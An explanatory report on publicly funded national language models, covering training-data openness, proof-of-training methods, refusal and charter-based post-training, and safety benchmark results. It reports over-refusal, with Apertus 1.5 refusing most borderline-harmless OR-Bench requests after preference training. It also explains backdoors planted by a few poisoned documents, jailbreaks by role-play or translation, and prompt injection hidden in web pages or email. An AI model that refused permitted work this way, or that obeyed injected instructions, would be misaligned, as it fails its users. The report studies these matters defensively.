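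The 99% is an estimate. For the first two phases, the team took its token counts from the datasets' descriptions, which used different counting methods. One of the German sources was a pre-release version of the HPLT-4 dataset, so anyone who downloads the final version may get somewhat different text. The missing 1.3% amounts to about 300 billion tokens, counting repeats. This gap hardly matters for training a similar model, but it matters a lot for ruling out hidden content.

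OpenEuroLLM left a larger but temporary gap when it released Prelude 9B, because it had not yet published the data from the final phase of training. It had planned for that phase to take up the last 20% of training, or about 2 trillion tokens. The project's schedule, *OELLM's Deliverables*, sets 31 July 2027 as the date for publishing the data behind its later, final models. It also set 31 July 2026 as the date for the first models, and Prelude came out four months after that.

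### Why nobody can match the weights to the data

Anyone can download and read the training data for Apertus, which a manager at Artificialy, a Swiss firm that builds on the model, described to Swissinfo as "transparent and verifiable public data". But nobody outside the project can verify that the published weights came from this data and nothing else.

Zingg and colleagues, all four of whom work at ETH Zurich, one of the institutions behind Apertus, make this argument about all fully open models. They compare models with open-source software, where a sceptical user can rebuild the program from the published code and check that the result matches the developer's version bit for bit. The equivalent for a language model would be to retrain it, which few organisations could afford.

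Even an organisation with enough money to repeat the training would get different weights, because computers round numbers and the order of addition can therefore change the result. Suppose a chip keeps only three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds 100.4 down to 100, and adding the other 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two 0.4s first, it gets 0.8, and adding 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. Real chips keep more digits, but they split long sums among thousands of small processors, and different hardware combines the parts in a different order. Each training step starts from the weights produced by the previous step, so tiny differences build up.

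A second training run could still produce a model that behaves much like the original. This would be reassuring, but it couldn't rule out a backdoor, meaning a hidden behaviour that a particular word or phrase sets off. A few poisoned documents can be enough to create one, and their effect could be hard to distinguish from the ordinary differences between two runs. Outsiders have to take the Apertus team's word that the harmless test documents it planted were the only ones.

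Even if outsiders could match the weights to the published data, they might not find hidden problems or know who caused them. Trillions of tokens are too many to inspect closely, and an attacker can disguise poisoned text. If someone did find a backdoor in the data, a stranger might have put it there by posting the text online, without the developer knowing. Other language models also wrote some of Apertus's preference data and helped to score it. Researchers have found that a model can pick up traits from the model that wrote its training data, and the developers of a fully open model may know little about how that other model was trained.

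### Ways to prove how a model was trained

Researchers have proposed several ways to prove that a developer trained a model as it says. In *proof-of-learning*, the developer keeps a record of the run, including weights saved at intervals and the data used between saves. A verifier repeats some of the steps and accepts the record if the results are close enough. But the verifier has to allow for rounding differences, and researchers have shown that dishonest developers can exploit this leeway. *Zero-knowledge proofs* avoid that problem by proving cryptographically that a computation was correct, without revealing the data. However, producing one for a large training run takes far too much computation.

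Software can also eliminate the rounding differences. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes a 1.6-billion-parameter model from the company Gensyn. Anyone can replay any of its pretraining steps and get exactly the same result. The training software makes every type of chip add numbers in the same order. It also fixes the order of the training text, however many chips take part, and the order in which the machines combine their results. Gensyn published all the pretraining data, a saved copy of the model for every 100 steps, and a hash for each step, which changes if the weights change at all. An auditor can replay a step on a single ordinary computer and compare the resulting hash with the published one.

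Training with reproducible calculations was about five times slower than normal. If the same ratio applied to Soofi S, its 253,000 chip-hours would become about 1.3 million. Gensyn trained OPEN-1B on roughly a tenth as much text as a comparable OLMo model, and OPEN-1B does worse on standard tests. The software that makes the calculations reproducible is proprietary, so auditors depend on Gensyn for part of the check. The audit covers pretraining but not post-training.

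No single auditor could replay the whole run, so Donaghy and colleagues want many people to check different steps. They would have to check nearly all of them. If auditors replay a random share m of the steps and the developer has tampered with k of them, the chance of catching at least one is about

1 − (1 − m)ᵏ

If outsiders check 1% of the training steps at random and the developer has altered ten, they have a less than 10% chance of catching any of the altered steps. A few documents may be enough to create a backdoor, so a dishonest developer wouldn't need to alter many steps.

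*Attested training* relies on hardware instead of repeating the training run. The developer runs the training code in a protected part of the chip called a trusted execution environment. The chip computes a hash that identifies the code and signs it with a key that the manufacturer has certified. The training software adds hashes of the data it used and the weights it produced. Anyone can compare the resulting signed report with the published code, data and weights, and the developer can't change any of them without creating a mismatch.

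So far, researchers have shown that this works for small models and for finetuning only. Zingg and colleagues expect the hardware limits to ease, because Nvidia now builds similar protection into its AI chips. But users would have to trust the manufacturer and trust that nobody can break into the protected part of the chip. That is awkward for a sovereign model, because a German ministry that wanted proof of how Soofi S was trained would be relying on an American company's signature.

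### What outsiders can still check

Zingg and colleagues conclude that users of a fully open model must still trust its developer, but they also list many checks that such a model allows and a closed one doesn't. Outsiders can read the training code, search the data, examine the weights and repeat small parts of the training. Most people who ask about training data have a fairly specific question, and these checks are often enough to answer it.

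A publisher, for example, can search the data for its articles. If it finds them, the developer can hardly deny having collected them. Finding none is weaker evidence, because the developer might also have used text outside that data. Testing the model won't settle the question either, because the methods for detecting whether a large model was trained on a particular text are weak.

Researchers can also check the training data for test questions, which would inflate a model's scores. Wan and colleagues found that none of the 13 companies they studied adequately disclosed this kind of overlap. The Soofi team deliberately trained on reworded practice questions from 25 standard tests and disclosed that four of these question sets were contaminated.

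Auditors can also test the disclosed data using copies of the model saved during training. OpenEuroLLM planned to save a copy of Prelude every 2,400 steps, or about 20 billion tokens. An auditor could start from one copy, train it on the published data and see whether the result resembles the next copy. Each interval is only about 0.2% of the run, so a well-equipped university could do this. The match would be rough because the published copies contain the weights but apparently not the running averages that the training algorithm also uses. An auditor might detect a large undisclosed dataset this way, but probably not a few dozen poisoned documents.

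Although some people argue that even a small risk of exposure keeps developers honest, Zingg and colleagues doubt that a risk this low has much effect. They are probably right about developers that set out to deceive. But many problems with training data are honest mistakes, such as a filter that misses half of its targets or a dataset with the wrong licence. Developers have no reason to hide mistakes they don't know about, and outsiders can find them in the published code and data.

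Regulators can check more than the public can because they can demand access. Zingg and colleagues suggest that the developer of a closed model could show its data to a government auditor in confidence and allow unannounced checks. The auditor would have the same difficulty matching the data to the weights, and a government's approval could give people more confidence than the evidence justifies. An inspector who watches the training would be better placed to check the match. Public computing centres such as the one that trained Apertus could allow this if a government asked.

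## How are the models trained to refuse harmful requests and answer contested questions?

Post-training mostly determines how a model responds to someone who wants help with a phishing email or asks whether abortion is wrong. An outsider could read all of the model's pretraining data and still not know how it would respond. Public developers put very different amounts of work into post-training. Some do none before release, while the Swiss team wrote a charter of principles and surveyed residents about it. Nearly all the developers that do post-training rely on companies' models for part of it.

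### Models released without safety training

Prelude 9B is a base model with no safety training, and OpenEuroLLM warns against using it as a chatbot. A base model treats a harmful request as the opening of a document and continues it, perhaps with an answer, a list of similar questions or an argument on an internet forum. This makes it awkward but not difficult to misuse, because a prompt that starts with a few questions and answers usually gets the model to answer the next question too.

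Tilde's model is also not yet "aligned with safety features", according to its model card, *TildeOpen-30b*. Tilde plans to build a specialised translation model on it. Some refusals would be unwelcome in a translation model, since a court or a newspaper needs a threat translated accurately.

Publishing a base model is normal practice. Apertus and EuroLLM are each available in base and instruct versions, so anyone can download a Swiss or EU-funded model that hasn't been trained to refuse. Prelude differs only in that it has no post-trained version yet.

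Singapore's SEA-LION can hold conversations, but AI Singapore warned in the 2025 model card for version 3.5 that it had not aligned the model for safety, and it left safety finetuning to developers. That version descends from a Llama instruct model, so it probably kept some of the refusal behavior Meta had trained, though AI Singapore didn't vouch for it.

### Refusals learned from other models

EuroLLM-22B's post-training is a single stage of supervised finetuning on about 10.6 million examples. For much of this data, the team took public collections of instructions, had DeepSeek, Qwen, Tülu and Llama models write new answers, and kept the answer with the highest score from a *reward model*, a language model trained to score answers for quality. *EuroLLM-22B* lists data for conversation, programming, mathematics and science, but names no dataset made for safety.

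An early version of EuroLLM nevertheless refused more harmful requests than Apertus did in the Apertus team's own tests. It presumably learned to do this from refusals scattered through the public datasets. If so, its refusals reflect a rough average of choices made at Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Ai2, and nobody on the European side had to decide which requests it should refuse.

Poland's PLLuM team relied more on people. It built a Polish preference set of about 100,000 examples by having annotators from varied backgrounds assess several answers to the same prompt. Some prompts dealt with controversial subjects, and others were meant to provoke the model into a bad answer.

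The non-profit Ai2 trained OLMo 3 (2025), its fully open model, on safety datasets that its researchers had made earlier. One, CoCoNot, covers requests that a model should decline or correct. Another, WildJailbreak, contains disguised harmful requests, along with harmless ones that sound suspicious, so that the model learns not to refuse everything that looks odd. OpenAI's models generated much of this text, so Japan's LLM-jp team would have to reject it under its rule against data from models with restrictive terms.

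### Japan's hand-written safety data

LLM-jp had an alternative in AnswerCarefully, a Japanese dataset of questions that need particular care and human-written answers to them. Liu and colleagues used 1,462 of its prompts to train LLM-jp-4. The model reasons in writing before it answers, so each training example needs reasoning as well as an answer. For most of the finetuning data, the team used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to write both. For AnswerCarefully, it kept the human answers and used gpt-oss-120b only to write reasoning that fit them.

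The team repeated the dataset sixteen times to give it more weight in training, but it still made up only about 0.2% of the finetuning text.

The next stage was preference training by direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the better answer in each pair more likely relative to the worse one. For each safety prompt, the finetuned model wrote four answers and gpt-oss-120b scored them for safety from 1 to 5. The team kept a pair if the best answer scored above 3 and the worst scored at least one point lower. It also dropped pairs in which one final answer was more than 1.5 times as long as the other, because a model can otherwise learn to prefer longer answers. This left 1,193 safety pairs out of 154,561 for the 8-billion-parameter model, and 1,327 out of 144,131 for the larger one.

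Refusing is a fairly easy behaviour to teach, so a few thousand examples may be quite effective, but they can't cover many kinds of harm in much detail. The Japanese team wrote the scoring instructions, but an American company's model, gpt-oss-120b, applied them. LLM-jp's rule on outside models allows this because gpt-oss-120b has an open-source licence. The rule protects the project's right to publish its work but doesn't address whose judgement shapes the model.

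### How Apertus learns from ranked answers

The Swiss team finetuned the first Apertus on about four million examples. About 1.4% of these came from two sources made at least partly for safety: CoCoNot (10,793 examples) and an Nvidia collection of chat and safety data (46,808). Another 226 examples illustrate the project's charter.

Preference training came next. Hernández-Cano and colleagues took prompts from the set that Ai2 had used for OLMo 2 and separated ordinary questions from contested ones. For each of the 380,537 ordinary prompts, five Llama and Qwen models wrote answers, and the finetuned Apertus wrote ten more. The reward model Skywork-Reward-V2 then scored them all. This Llama model was trained on 26 million pairs of better and worse answers, which people and AI systems had selected together. The team saw no need for a specifically Swiss standard for answers to ordinary questions,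 such as those about chemistry homework or a broken spreadsheet.

To train on these scores, the team used Quantile Reward Policy Optimization (QRPO), a method that some of its members had helped to develop. Raw reward scores have no fixed scale. A score of 4 might be excellent for a hard question and poor for an easy one. QRPO therefore replaces the score with a rank among the model's own answers:

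R(x, y) = share of the model's own answers to prompt x that score no higher than answer y

Suppose Apertus's ten answers to a prompt score −3.1, −1.2, 0.4, 0.9, 2.0, 2.2, 3.5, 4.1, 6.0 and 7.5. A new answer that scores 4.8 does better than eight of them, so its *quantile reward* R is 0.8. Training then minimises

L = E[(R(x, y) − β log Z − β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)))²]

where E is the average over all prompts and answers in the data, π(y|x) is the probability that the model now gives to answer y, and π₀(y|x) is the probability it gave before this stage. The number β controls how closely the model must stay to where it started. The loss for an answer reaches zero when

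π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) = exp(R(x, y) / β) / Z

So each answer has a target for how much its probability should rise or fall. Z makes the probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1. Calculating Z from raw scores would require an average over every answer the model could give. Using ranks makes this easy because the ranks of a model's own answers are spread evenly between 0 and 1, whatever the raw scores are, which gives Z = β(exp(1/β) − 1).

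With β set to 0.5 for illustration, Z is about 3.19, and the targets for some new answers look like this:

| Raw score | Own answers it beats | Quantile reward | Target for its probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 of 10 | 0.3 | × 0.57 |
| 2.6 | 6 of 10 | 0.6 | × 1.04 |
| 4.8 | 8 of 10 | 0.8 | × 1.55 |
| 12 | 10 of 10 | 1.0 | × 2.31 |
| 50 | 10 of 10 | 1.0 | × 2.31 |

The last two rows have the same target. An answer that gets an unusually high score by exploiting a quirk of the reward model gains no more than any other answer that beats all ten.

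Apertus uses a much smaller β, which averages about 0.03 after the team divides it by the length of the answer. At that value, only answers that match or beat at least nine of the model's own ten have a target above 1, and the rest should become less likely. The team also chose one training answer that beat all of Apertus's own and one from around the bottom fifth.

DPO would have been the standard choice, but it learns only which of two answers is better. It sometimes makes both answers less likely, so the model drifts towards answers nobody has checked. In the team's comparison, DPO and QRPO did about equally well on the 8-billion-parameter model, and QRPO did better on the 70-billion-parameter one.

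### The decision not to resist jailbreaks

A *jailbreak* is a prompt that gets a model to comply with a request it would otherwise refuse, for instance by presenting a harmful request as part of a story or role-play. AI companies put a lot of effort into training models to resist jailbreaks. Hernández-Cano and colleagues "do not pursue jailbreak resistance" and instead rely on guardrails that deployers add.

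The Apertus team didn't prioritize resistance to jailbreaks, mainly because anyone who has the weights can train the refusals away, so resistance to clever prompts would add little protection. The team also points out that stronger refusals make a model less useful, because it starts to refuse harmless requests too. Most safety research deals with English, and refusals learned in English carry over poorly to other languages, so translating a harmful request can work as a jailbreak. Apertus had post-training data in 149 languages and pretraining data in 1,811, and the team couldn't test its safety in all of them.

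This reasoning is hard to fault for someone with bad intentions and a private copy, who can use the base model or finetune the instruct model. But many people who might try a jailbreak don't have a private copy or don't know how to finetune one. They use a chat service that somebody else runs and can only try to get around the model's refusals with prompts, so the model's resistance to jailbreaks matters. Public AI offers Apertus 1.5 to anyone through a public website, including one version that needs no login (*With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland*, 2026). The Swiss company Proton has also offered it in its assistant Lumo since September 2026 (Anchisi, *Apertus partners with Proton's Lumo AI assistant*, 2026).

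The attacker may also be someone other than the user. A stranger can hide instructions in a web page or email to try to make an assistant that reads it act against its user's interests. The user doesn't want to remove any safeguards in this case, and being able to do so doesn't protect them.

A guardrail can deal with both cases, but the Apertus project supplies none with the weights. A large host can build its own or run one of the open-weight safety classifiers that companies publish, but a school or small firm that installs the 8-billion-parameter model on its own machine may well run it without a guardrail. The team's safety advisory for the first version says that nobody should deploy the model without extensive further alignment and testing for the intended use, but it's doubtful that many small users do this.

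Ai2, by contrast, trains OLMo on jailbreaks even though the safety training is just as easy to remove, since Ai2 publishes the model's weights, data and code. The Swiss argument therefore depends on openness, but also on how much usefulness a developer is willing to give up to stop casual misuse and how many languages it has to cover.

The swiss-ai team has begun to measure the problem. Its model card for the smaller new version, *Apertus-v1.5-8B*, lists MultiJail, a set of harmful requests in several languages, among its safety tests. It also lists RealGuardrails, which checks whether a model keeps to its operator's instructions when a user pushes against them.

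### Finding the contested questions

Training a model to refuse requests such as help with building a bomb is controversial only in borderline cases. Questions about immigration, religion or gun ownership are harder, because a model that refuses them all is of little use and any answer will displease some people. The Apertus team used a separate process for these questions.

The team used Alibaba's Qwen3-32B as a classifier to find controversial prompts. A prompt counted as controversial if the answer depends on a person's ideological commitments and there may be no neutral answer. Technical, factual and mathematical questions counted as ordinary because they have the same right answer regardless of a person's politics. The team tested several models and wordings against 800 labels from volunteers at ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the best combination agreed with the volunteers 73% of the time.

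No classifier could score much higher than this, because people don't share a clear idea of what counts as contested. The volunteers were unanimous on only 52% of the items, and any two of them agreed 66% of the time. The errors still matter, because if the classifier mistakes a political question for an ordinary one, the general-purpose reward model scores the answers without using the Swiss principles.

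The team then added prompts from two other collections. One contains toxic prompts in many languages. The other, PRISM, contains conversations in which people from different countries talked to language models about values and controversies. This brought the contested set to 72,698 prompts, about 16% of the total. PRISM found that what people want from a model varies a good deal between countries and cultures, and the Swiss team cites that finding as its reason for not using an off-the-shelf reward model for the contested prompts.

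### The Swiss AI Charter

For contested questions, the team used *constitutional AI*, a method the American company Anthropic introduced in 2022. The developer writes down principles, and a language model scores answers by how well they follow those principles, so that people don't have to compare answers one by one. The Swiss AI Charter contains the team's principles, in eleven articles on a little over two pages. It draws on Swiss constitutional traditions such as neutrality, consensus-building, federalism and multilingualism.

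Each article consists of three to nine numbered clauses. Article 10, on human agency, requires that people always keep ultimate control. The AI must not develop or express interests of its own, "including any form of self-preservation or power-seeking", and its answers should help people decide for themselves rather than become dependent on it. The ban on power-seeking draws more on AI safety research than on Swiss tradition.

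Hernández-Cano and colleagues then surveyed 163 Swiss residents recruited through the online panel Prolific and a laboratory at ETH Zurich. About 88% passed an attention check, leaving roughly 143 people. Each of them read the articles in random order and said how far an AI chatbot should follow each one.

| Article | "Always" or "definitely yes" | Agreement, leaving out neutral answers |
|---|---|---|
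| 1. Response quality | 75.2% | 99.4% |
| 2. Knowledge and reasoning standards | 87.1% | 99.4% |
| 3. Respectful communication | 70.3% | 95.4% |
| 4. Preventing harm | 91.3% | 98.9% |
| 5. Resolving value conflicts | 67.6% | 97.5% |
| 6. Professional competence boundaries | 61.8% | 92.6% |
| 7. Collective decision-making | 61.0% | 94.9% |
| 8. Autonomy and personal boundaries | 72.6% | 96.4% |
| 9. Long-term orientation and sustainability | 59.5% | 93.6% |
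| 10. Human agency | 70.2% | 96.7% |
| 11. AI identity and limits | 66.1% | 95.8% |

The team reports an average agreement of 97.3%. The eleven figures average 96.4%, but this doesn't change the result that almost nobody objected to anything.

The survey supports the claim that Swiss residents find the charter acceptable, but not the team's stronger conclusion that it "captures shared Swiss values". Few people anywhere would object to a chatbot that is accurate and polite, and without respondents from other countries, the survey can't show whether these values are particularly Swiss. Participants judged each article separately, so they never had to choose between them. They also saw no answers that a model had given under the principles, and two people who both want a chatbot to "prevent harm" can disagree about whether it should explain how to get an abortion.

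In a second task, participants ranked the articles by importance. They put knowledge and reasoning far ahead of the rest, which suggests that residents most want a national model to get its facts right. They also ranked preventing harm and human agency highly. They gave lower ranks to collective decision-making, long-term orientation and resolving value conflicts, the articles that most clearly reflect the Swiss habits of consensus and compromise.

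### Who applies the charter

A two-page charter leaves a lot open to interpretation, and for the first Apertus, the team left that interpretation to Qwen3-32B. The model was given the full charter, a question and an answer, and was told to rate the answer from 1 to 9 without thinking or explaining. The team then averaged the possible ratings, weighting each by the probability the model gave it. If the model gives 20% to a 6, 50% to a 7 and 30% to an 8, the score is 7.1. This allows finer distinctions than a single whole number. Qwen3-32B also compared the five best answers to each prompt in pairs, which had been slightly more accurate in tests but takes more computing. QRPO needs only a ranking, so it could use these results directly.

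The team tested the judge by having Qwen3-32B make a good answer worse in several steps, then checking whether the judge's scores fell in the same order. They mostly did, which shows that the judge can recognise a bad answer, but not that its scores match Swiss people's ratings on questions that divide them. Testing that would require Swiss people to rate the answers.

The same Alibaba model picked out the contested questions, wrote some of the candidate answers, produced the test material and marked the results. If the model is biased on some subject, the bias would affect every step, and the test wouldn't reveal it.

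Schlag's slides from May 2026 state that Apertus's behaviour is "trained without direct human feedback". *Apertus: Swiss open source artificial intelligence*, from the University of Lugano (USI), could suggest more human involvement because it is less clear about who checks the model's responses. It quotes Andrea-Emilio Rizzoli, who directs a Swiss AI institute, explaining that the developers wanted answers in line with the principles of Swiss democracy, so there is a check on which responses are appropriate.

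The same slides describe an improvement in which several strong open-weight models now judge the answers instead of one. This makes one company's slant less likely to decide the outcome, as long as the judges differ from each other. But models trained on much the same web text, and partly on each other's output, may differ less than their makers' nationalities suggest.

With Apertus 1.5, the Swiss AI Charter also became the Apertus Charter, which suits a model that Public AI distributes internationally. The charter now has its own training stage, which Xu and colleagues call charter alignment and carry out with a method named SDPO. Public AI says version 1.5 follows the charter more closely than its predecessor.

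The charter's third article calls for fairness, but *Swiss AI shows bias despite transparency efforts* (Ibrahim, 2025) reported that the first Apertus reproduced biases already present in large commercial systems. Until the partnership with Proton, the researchers had no direct feedback from everyday use, so they had little chance to see how the model handled contested subjects outside their own tests. Lumo users will be the first sizeable group whose reactions can reach the developers.

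Whoever hosts the model can also influence how it responds. The first version came with a recommended system prompt, a hidden text that precedes every conversation, which contained a short form of the charter. A host can shorten, replace or remove this prompt.

### Who should choose a national model's values?

The best argument for a charter like the Swiss one is that a model trained without one still reflects value judgments. EuroLLM's standards for what to refuse come from a handful of American and Chinese models, and a Portuguese or Estonian user who dislikes them has no document to cite and nobody obvious to complain to. The Swiss charter takes ten minutes to read, and its clauses are numbered, so a critic can say which one is wrong or show that the model violates it. The project also plans to open the text to revision by other institutions and the public, which would address the complaint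 that a group of university researchers wrote it.

The method could be misused because it works equally well with any charter. Neither QRPO nor the judge's instructions require the principles to be liberal. A government that wanted its national model to praise the ruling party could rewrite the two-page charter, have a language model rescore the same 72,698 prompts, and repeat a training stage that costs very little compared with pretraining. A public developer that depends on the state for funding and its supercomputer may find such a request hard to refuse.

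China is an extreme case of government control over how models answer. Its rules for public AI services, in force since August 2023, require providers to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites subversion of state power. Under a 2024 technical standard, a model should refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a set that it ought to answer. In 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested DeepSeek's models and found that they repeated misleading Chinese government narratives about four times as often as American models did. The testers work for a rival government, but DeepSeek publishes its weights, so others can check the finding.

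Because DeepSeek is a private company, this is evidence of what a state can demand by law, not of how publicly funded research teams behave. It still matters for the Swiss project, because Alibaba works under the same rules as DeepSeek and its model judged which answers to political questions best fitted Swiss values. That probably did no harm on most Swiss controversies, but on Taiwan or Tibet the model could have marked down frank answers for reasons unrelated to the charter. A country that tries to give its model local values can thus import another state's influence through the judge model, even without interference from its own government.

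Part of the finetuning data for LLM-jp-4, Japan's publicly backed model, consists of 249 questions and answers about the project itself, including some on safety. Professional annotators wrote the questions, and volunteers from within the consortium supplied the answers. Liu and colleagues describe no role for a ministry or public consultation, so the people who built the model also decided how it should answer questions about its own safety.

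Publishing a model's principles does little on its own to prevent state influence, since the Chinese rules are public too. It helps where people can criticise the principles without risk and the developer is free to ignore a minister. People in Switzerland can easily make such criticisms, but the developer's freedom depends on how universities and computing centres are funded, which a charter can't change.

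Open weights offer some protection that a closed state model lacks. The Apertus team published the prompts, the training code and the charter, so a newspaper or political party that objects to the official values can write its own two-page charter and train a rival version. Most people will keep using the default, so it still matters. But a government that tampered with it could not stop anyone from comparing the new version with the old one, which thousands of people would already have on their own machines.

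## What do public developers test before release, and what do the results show?

Only testing can establish whether a model follows its charter. Testing before release matters more for open weights than for a chat service, because nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded. Public developers differ widely in how much they test. The Swiss team ran fifteen automated tests of safety and related behaviour on Apertus 1.5, plus a round of manual tests. The teams behind EuroLLM-22B and Germany's Soofi S report no safety tests.

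### What a release evaluation can cover

Public developers most often test for bias and toxicity. BBQ consists of multiple-choice questions about people from different social groups, worded so that a biased model will choose the stereotyped answer. ToxiGen measures whether a model can recognise hateful text that contains no obvious slurs.

HarmBench measures how often a model complies with harmful requests, such as requests for malware, harassment or fabricated news. Testers send the requests plainly or with jailbreaks, and use a second language model to check whether each answer complies.

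A model can comply with a request to help build a weapon without giving any useful information, so some developers also test for dangerous capabilities. The WMDP benchmark does this with multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Testers compare the probabilities the model assigns to the options, so a refusal to answer doesn't lower the score.

Testers of open weights also need to know how a model behaves after someone has altered it. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safeguards while finetuning it, and standard tests often missed the change.

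| Model | Bias and toxicity | Harmful requests | Dangerous capabilities | Tests with refusals removed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.0 | Yes | Yes | Manual tests | Yes | Hernández-Cano and colleagues |
| Apertus 1.5 | Yes | Yes | WMDP and manual tests | Yes | Xu and colleagues |
| LLM-jp-4 | None reported | One Japanese test | None reported | None reported | Liu and colleagues |
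| EuroLLM-22B | None reported | None reported | None reported | None reported | *EuroLLM-22B* |
| Soofi S | None reported | None reported | None reported | None reported | Droste and colleagues |

The developers of Soofi S have a partial excuse, because the model is a base model and has no trained refusals to test. But developers can still test a base model for bias and dangerous knowledge, as the Apertus team does.

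TruthfulQA, a common test of whether a model repeats popular misconceptions, is unsuitable for testing Soofi S because the test's questions are in one of the four test sets that were included in the training data by mistake. Droste and colleagues monitored scores during training but did not notice the contamination, because the score on another of the four, the science exam GPQA, rose gradually from 32.3 to 43.4, much like scores on uncontaminated tests. Outsiders found the GPQA questions shortly after release by reading the published dataset.

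### The 2025 comparison

Hernández-Cano and colleagues tested the first Apertus in 2025 alongside 18 other models. The table shows their results for eight instruct models with state or EU backing and seven open-weight models from companies. All fifteen are now more than a year old. The HarmBench columns give the percentage of harmful requests that the model complied with, so lower is better. Higher is better for BBQ and ToxiGen.

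| Model | Backing or company | HarmBench overall | Plain requests | Jailbreaks | BBQ | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroLLM-9B | EU | 6.0 | 3.4 | 6.6 | 65.0 | 51.5 |
| ALLaM-7B preview | Saudi Arabia | 7.0 | 2.8 | 7.9 | 57.7 | 84.3 |
| EuroLLM-22B preview | EU | 8.0 | 5.3 | 8.5 | 66.3 | 82.3 |
| Salamandra-7B | Spain | 14.5 | 10.3 | 15.4 | 63.9 | 81.3 |
| Apertus-70B | Switzerland | 31.9 | 10.3 | 36.2 | 67.4 | 70.3 |
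| Minerva-7B | Italy | 33.9 | 23.8 | 35.9 | 45.7 | 50.7 |
| Apertus-8B | Switzerland | 35.2 | 16.2 | 39.0 | 63.9 | 80.2 |
| Teuken-7B | Germany | 45.3 | 53.3 | 43.7 | 57.9 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Alibaba | 10.6 | 13.1 | 10.1 | 70.8 | 86.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | Alibaba | 12.0 | 11.6 | 12.1 | 78.4 | 85.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | Alibaba | 16.2 | 10.3 | 17.4 | 72.9 | 84.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Meta | 38.1 | 18.8 | 42.0 | 73.6 | 84.7 |
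| Llama-3.3-70B | Meta | 38.8 | 24.7 | 41.6 | 72.0 | 87.4 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Google | 42.2 | 25.0 | 45.7 | 75.2 | 86.7 |
| Gemma-3-27B | Google | 49.4 | 29.1 | 53.5 | 74.5 | 86.3 |

The average overall HarmBench scores are

public: (6.0 + 7.0 + 8.0 + 14.5 + 31.9 + 33.9 + 35.2 + 45.3) / 8 = 181.8 / 8 = 22.7

company: (10.6 + 12.0 + 16.2 + 38.1 + 38.8 + 42.2 + 49.4) / 7 = 207.3 / 7 = 29.6

On average, the public models comply 6.9 percentage points less often, but this is weak evidence about public developers in general. Scores within each group differ by about 39 points, more than five times that gap. The gap also depends on which models are in the sample. Without Google's two models, the company average falls to 23.1, almost the same as the public one. Adding Hugging Face's SmolLM3, which scored 51.1, to the company group raises its average to 32.3.

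But models from the same developer score alike. Alibaba's three are within 6 points of each other, Google's two within about 7, and the Apertus and EuroLLM pairs each within 4. So a model's score depends heavily on its developer's post-training recipe and hardly at all on who funded the model.

The overall score also mainly measures resistance to jailbreaks, since the figures fit a mix of five jailbreak attempts for every plain request. Apertus-70B, for example, complied with 10.3% of plain requests and 36.2% of jailbreak attempts, which gives an overall score of (10.3 + 5 × 36.2) / 6 = 31.9. The Swiss team chose not to train against jailbreaks, and this accounts for most of the model's poor result. On plain requests, it complied as rarely as the best of the company models.

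### What a low score can hide

A model's low compliance rate may mean that it is too weak to follow the prompt. Teuken shows signs of this, since it complied with 53.3% of plain requests but only 43.7% of jailbreaks. Jailbreaks are often long and convoluted, and a weak model may lose track of them.

EuroLLM-9B has the lowest HarmBench score in the table and refuses most harmful requests. However, it scored 51.5% on ToxiGen, where guessing would give about 50%, so it could not reliably identify hateful text, at least in that test's format.

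Company and public models differ much more clearly on BBQ and ToxiGen than on HarmBench. Every company model beats every public model on BBQ, where company models average 73.9 and public models 61.0. On ToxiGen the averages are 85.9 and 69.7. These gaps probably reflect general ability more than the developers' attitude to bias, since a model has to understand a BBQ question to answer it correctly.

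HarmBench also contains 80 requests for copyrighted text, a quarter of the total. A model can't reproduce lyrics it never memorised, so Apertus may do well on these requests because its Goldfish training limits memorisation, not because it refuses them.

Safety results can depend heavily on which model judges the answers. In *Safety Evaluation of an Institutional LLM-RAG Deployment*, Dandapani, Mohan and colleagues (2026) tested a system that the United Nations International Computing Centre had built on Apertus to answer questions from World Bank documents. HarmBench's official classifier classified 2.19% of the system's answers as complying with harmful requests, while a Llama model classified 12.81% of the same answers that way.

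The official classifier failed on 47.5% of the 320 answers because they were too long. Its unsafe rate of 2.19% is 7 out of all 320 answers, which counts every failure as a safe answer. Among the roughly 168 answers it could process, the rate is 4.2%.

The researchers describe the 2.19% as an order-of-magnitude drop from 31.9%, which they give as Apertus's score on its own for direct requests. But 31.9% is its overall score, which mostly reflects jailbreaks. Its score for direct requests is 10.3%, and the Llama judge's figure is higher. The comparison therefore can't establish that the classifiers and document search the UN centre added made Apertus much safer.

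Politically slanted falsehoods were a bigger problem for the system than harmful requests. When a question contained such a falsehood, the system accepted it 92.7% of the time. Even on topics where the system answered correctly without the falsehood, it accepted the falsehood 53.3% of the time. Left-wing and right-wing falsehoods were about equally effective. A version of the system built on GPT-5 was about 50 percentage points better at declining questions that the documents couldn't answer. One of the researchers, Martin Jaggi, is a leader of the Apertus project, which makes these unflattering results easier to believe.

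### Apertus 1.5 refuses far more

Xu and colleagues report that the larger Apertus 1.5 improved clearly, to 80.5 on BBQ and 86.8 on ToxiGen, roughly level with the company models in 2025. The smaller model improved only slightly, to 67.6 and 81.7.

The new models also refuse much more often on the hard part of OR-Bench, a set of requests that sound harmful but are mostly harmless. The team repeated this test after each stage of post-training.

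| After this stage | Refusals, 8B model | Refusals, 70B model |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised finetuning | 3.6% | 2.9% |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 24.7% |
| Preference training | 79.0% | 67.6% |
| Charter alignment | 81.5% | Not used |

Xu and colleagues point out that some of the requests deserve a refusal, so only the trend is meaningful. One round of preference training turned an 8B model that answered nearly everything into one that refused about four out of five of these requests, even though the project had argued against strong refusals. The model's score for following the Apertus charter rose from 34.3 to 56.8 in the same stage, so the judges that ranked the training answers may have ranked cautious answers higher.

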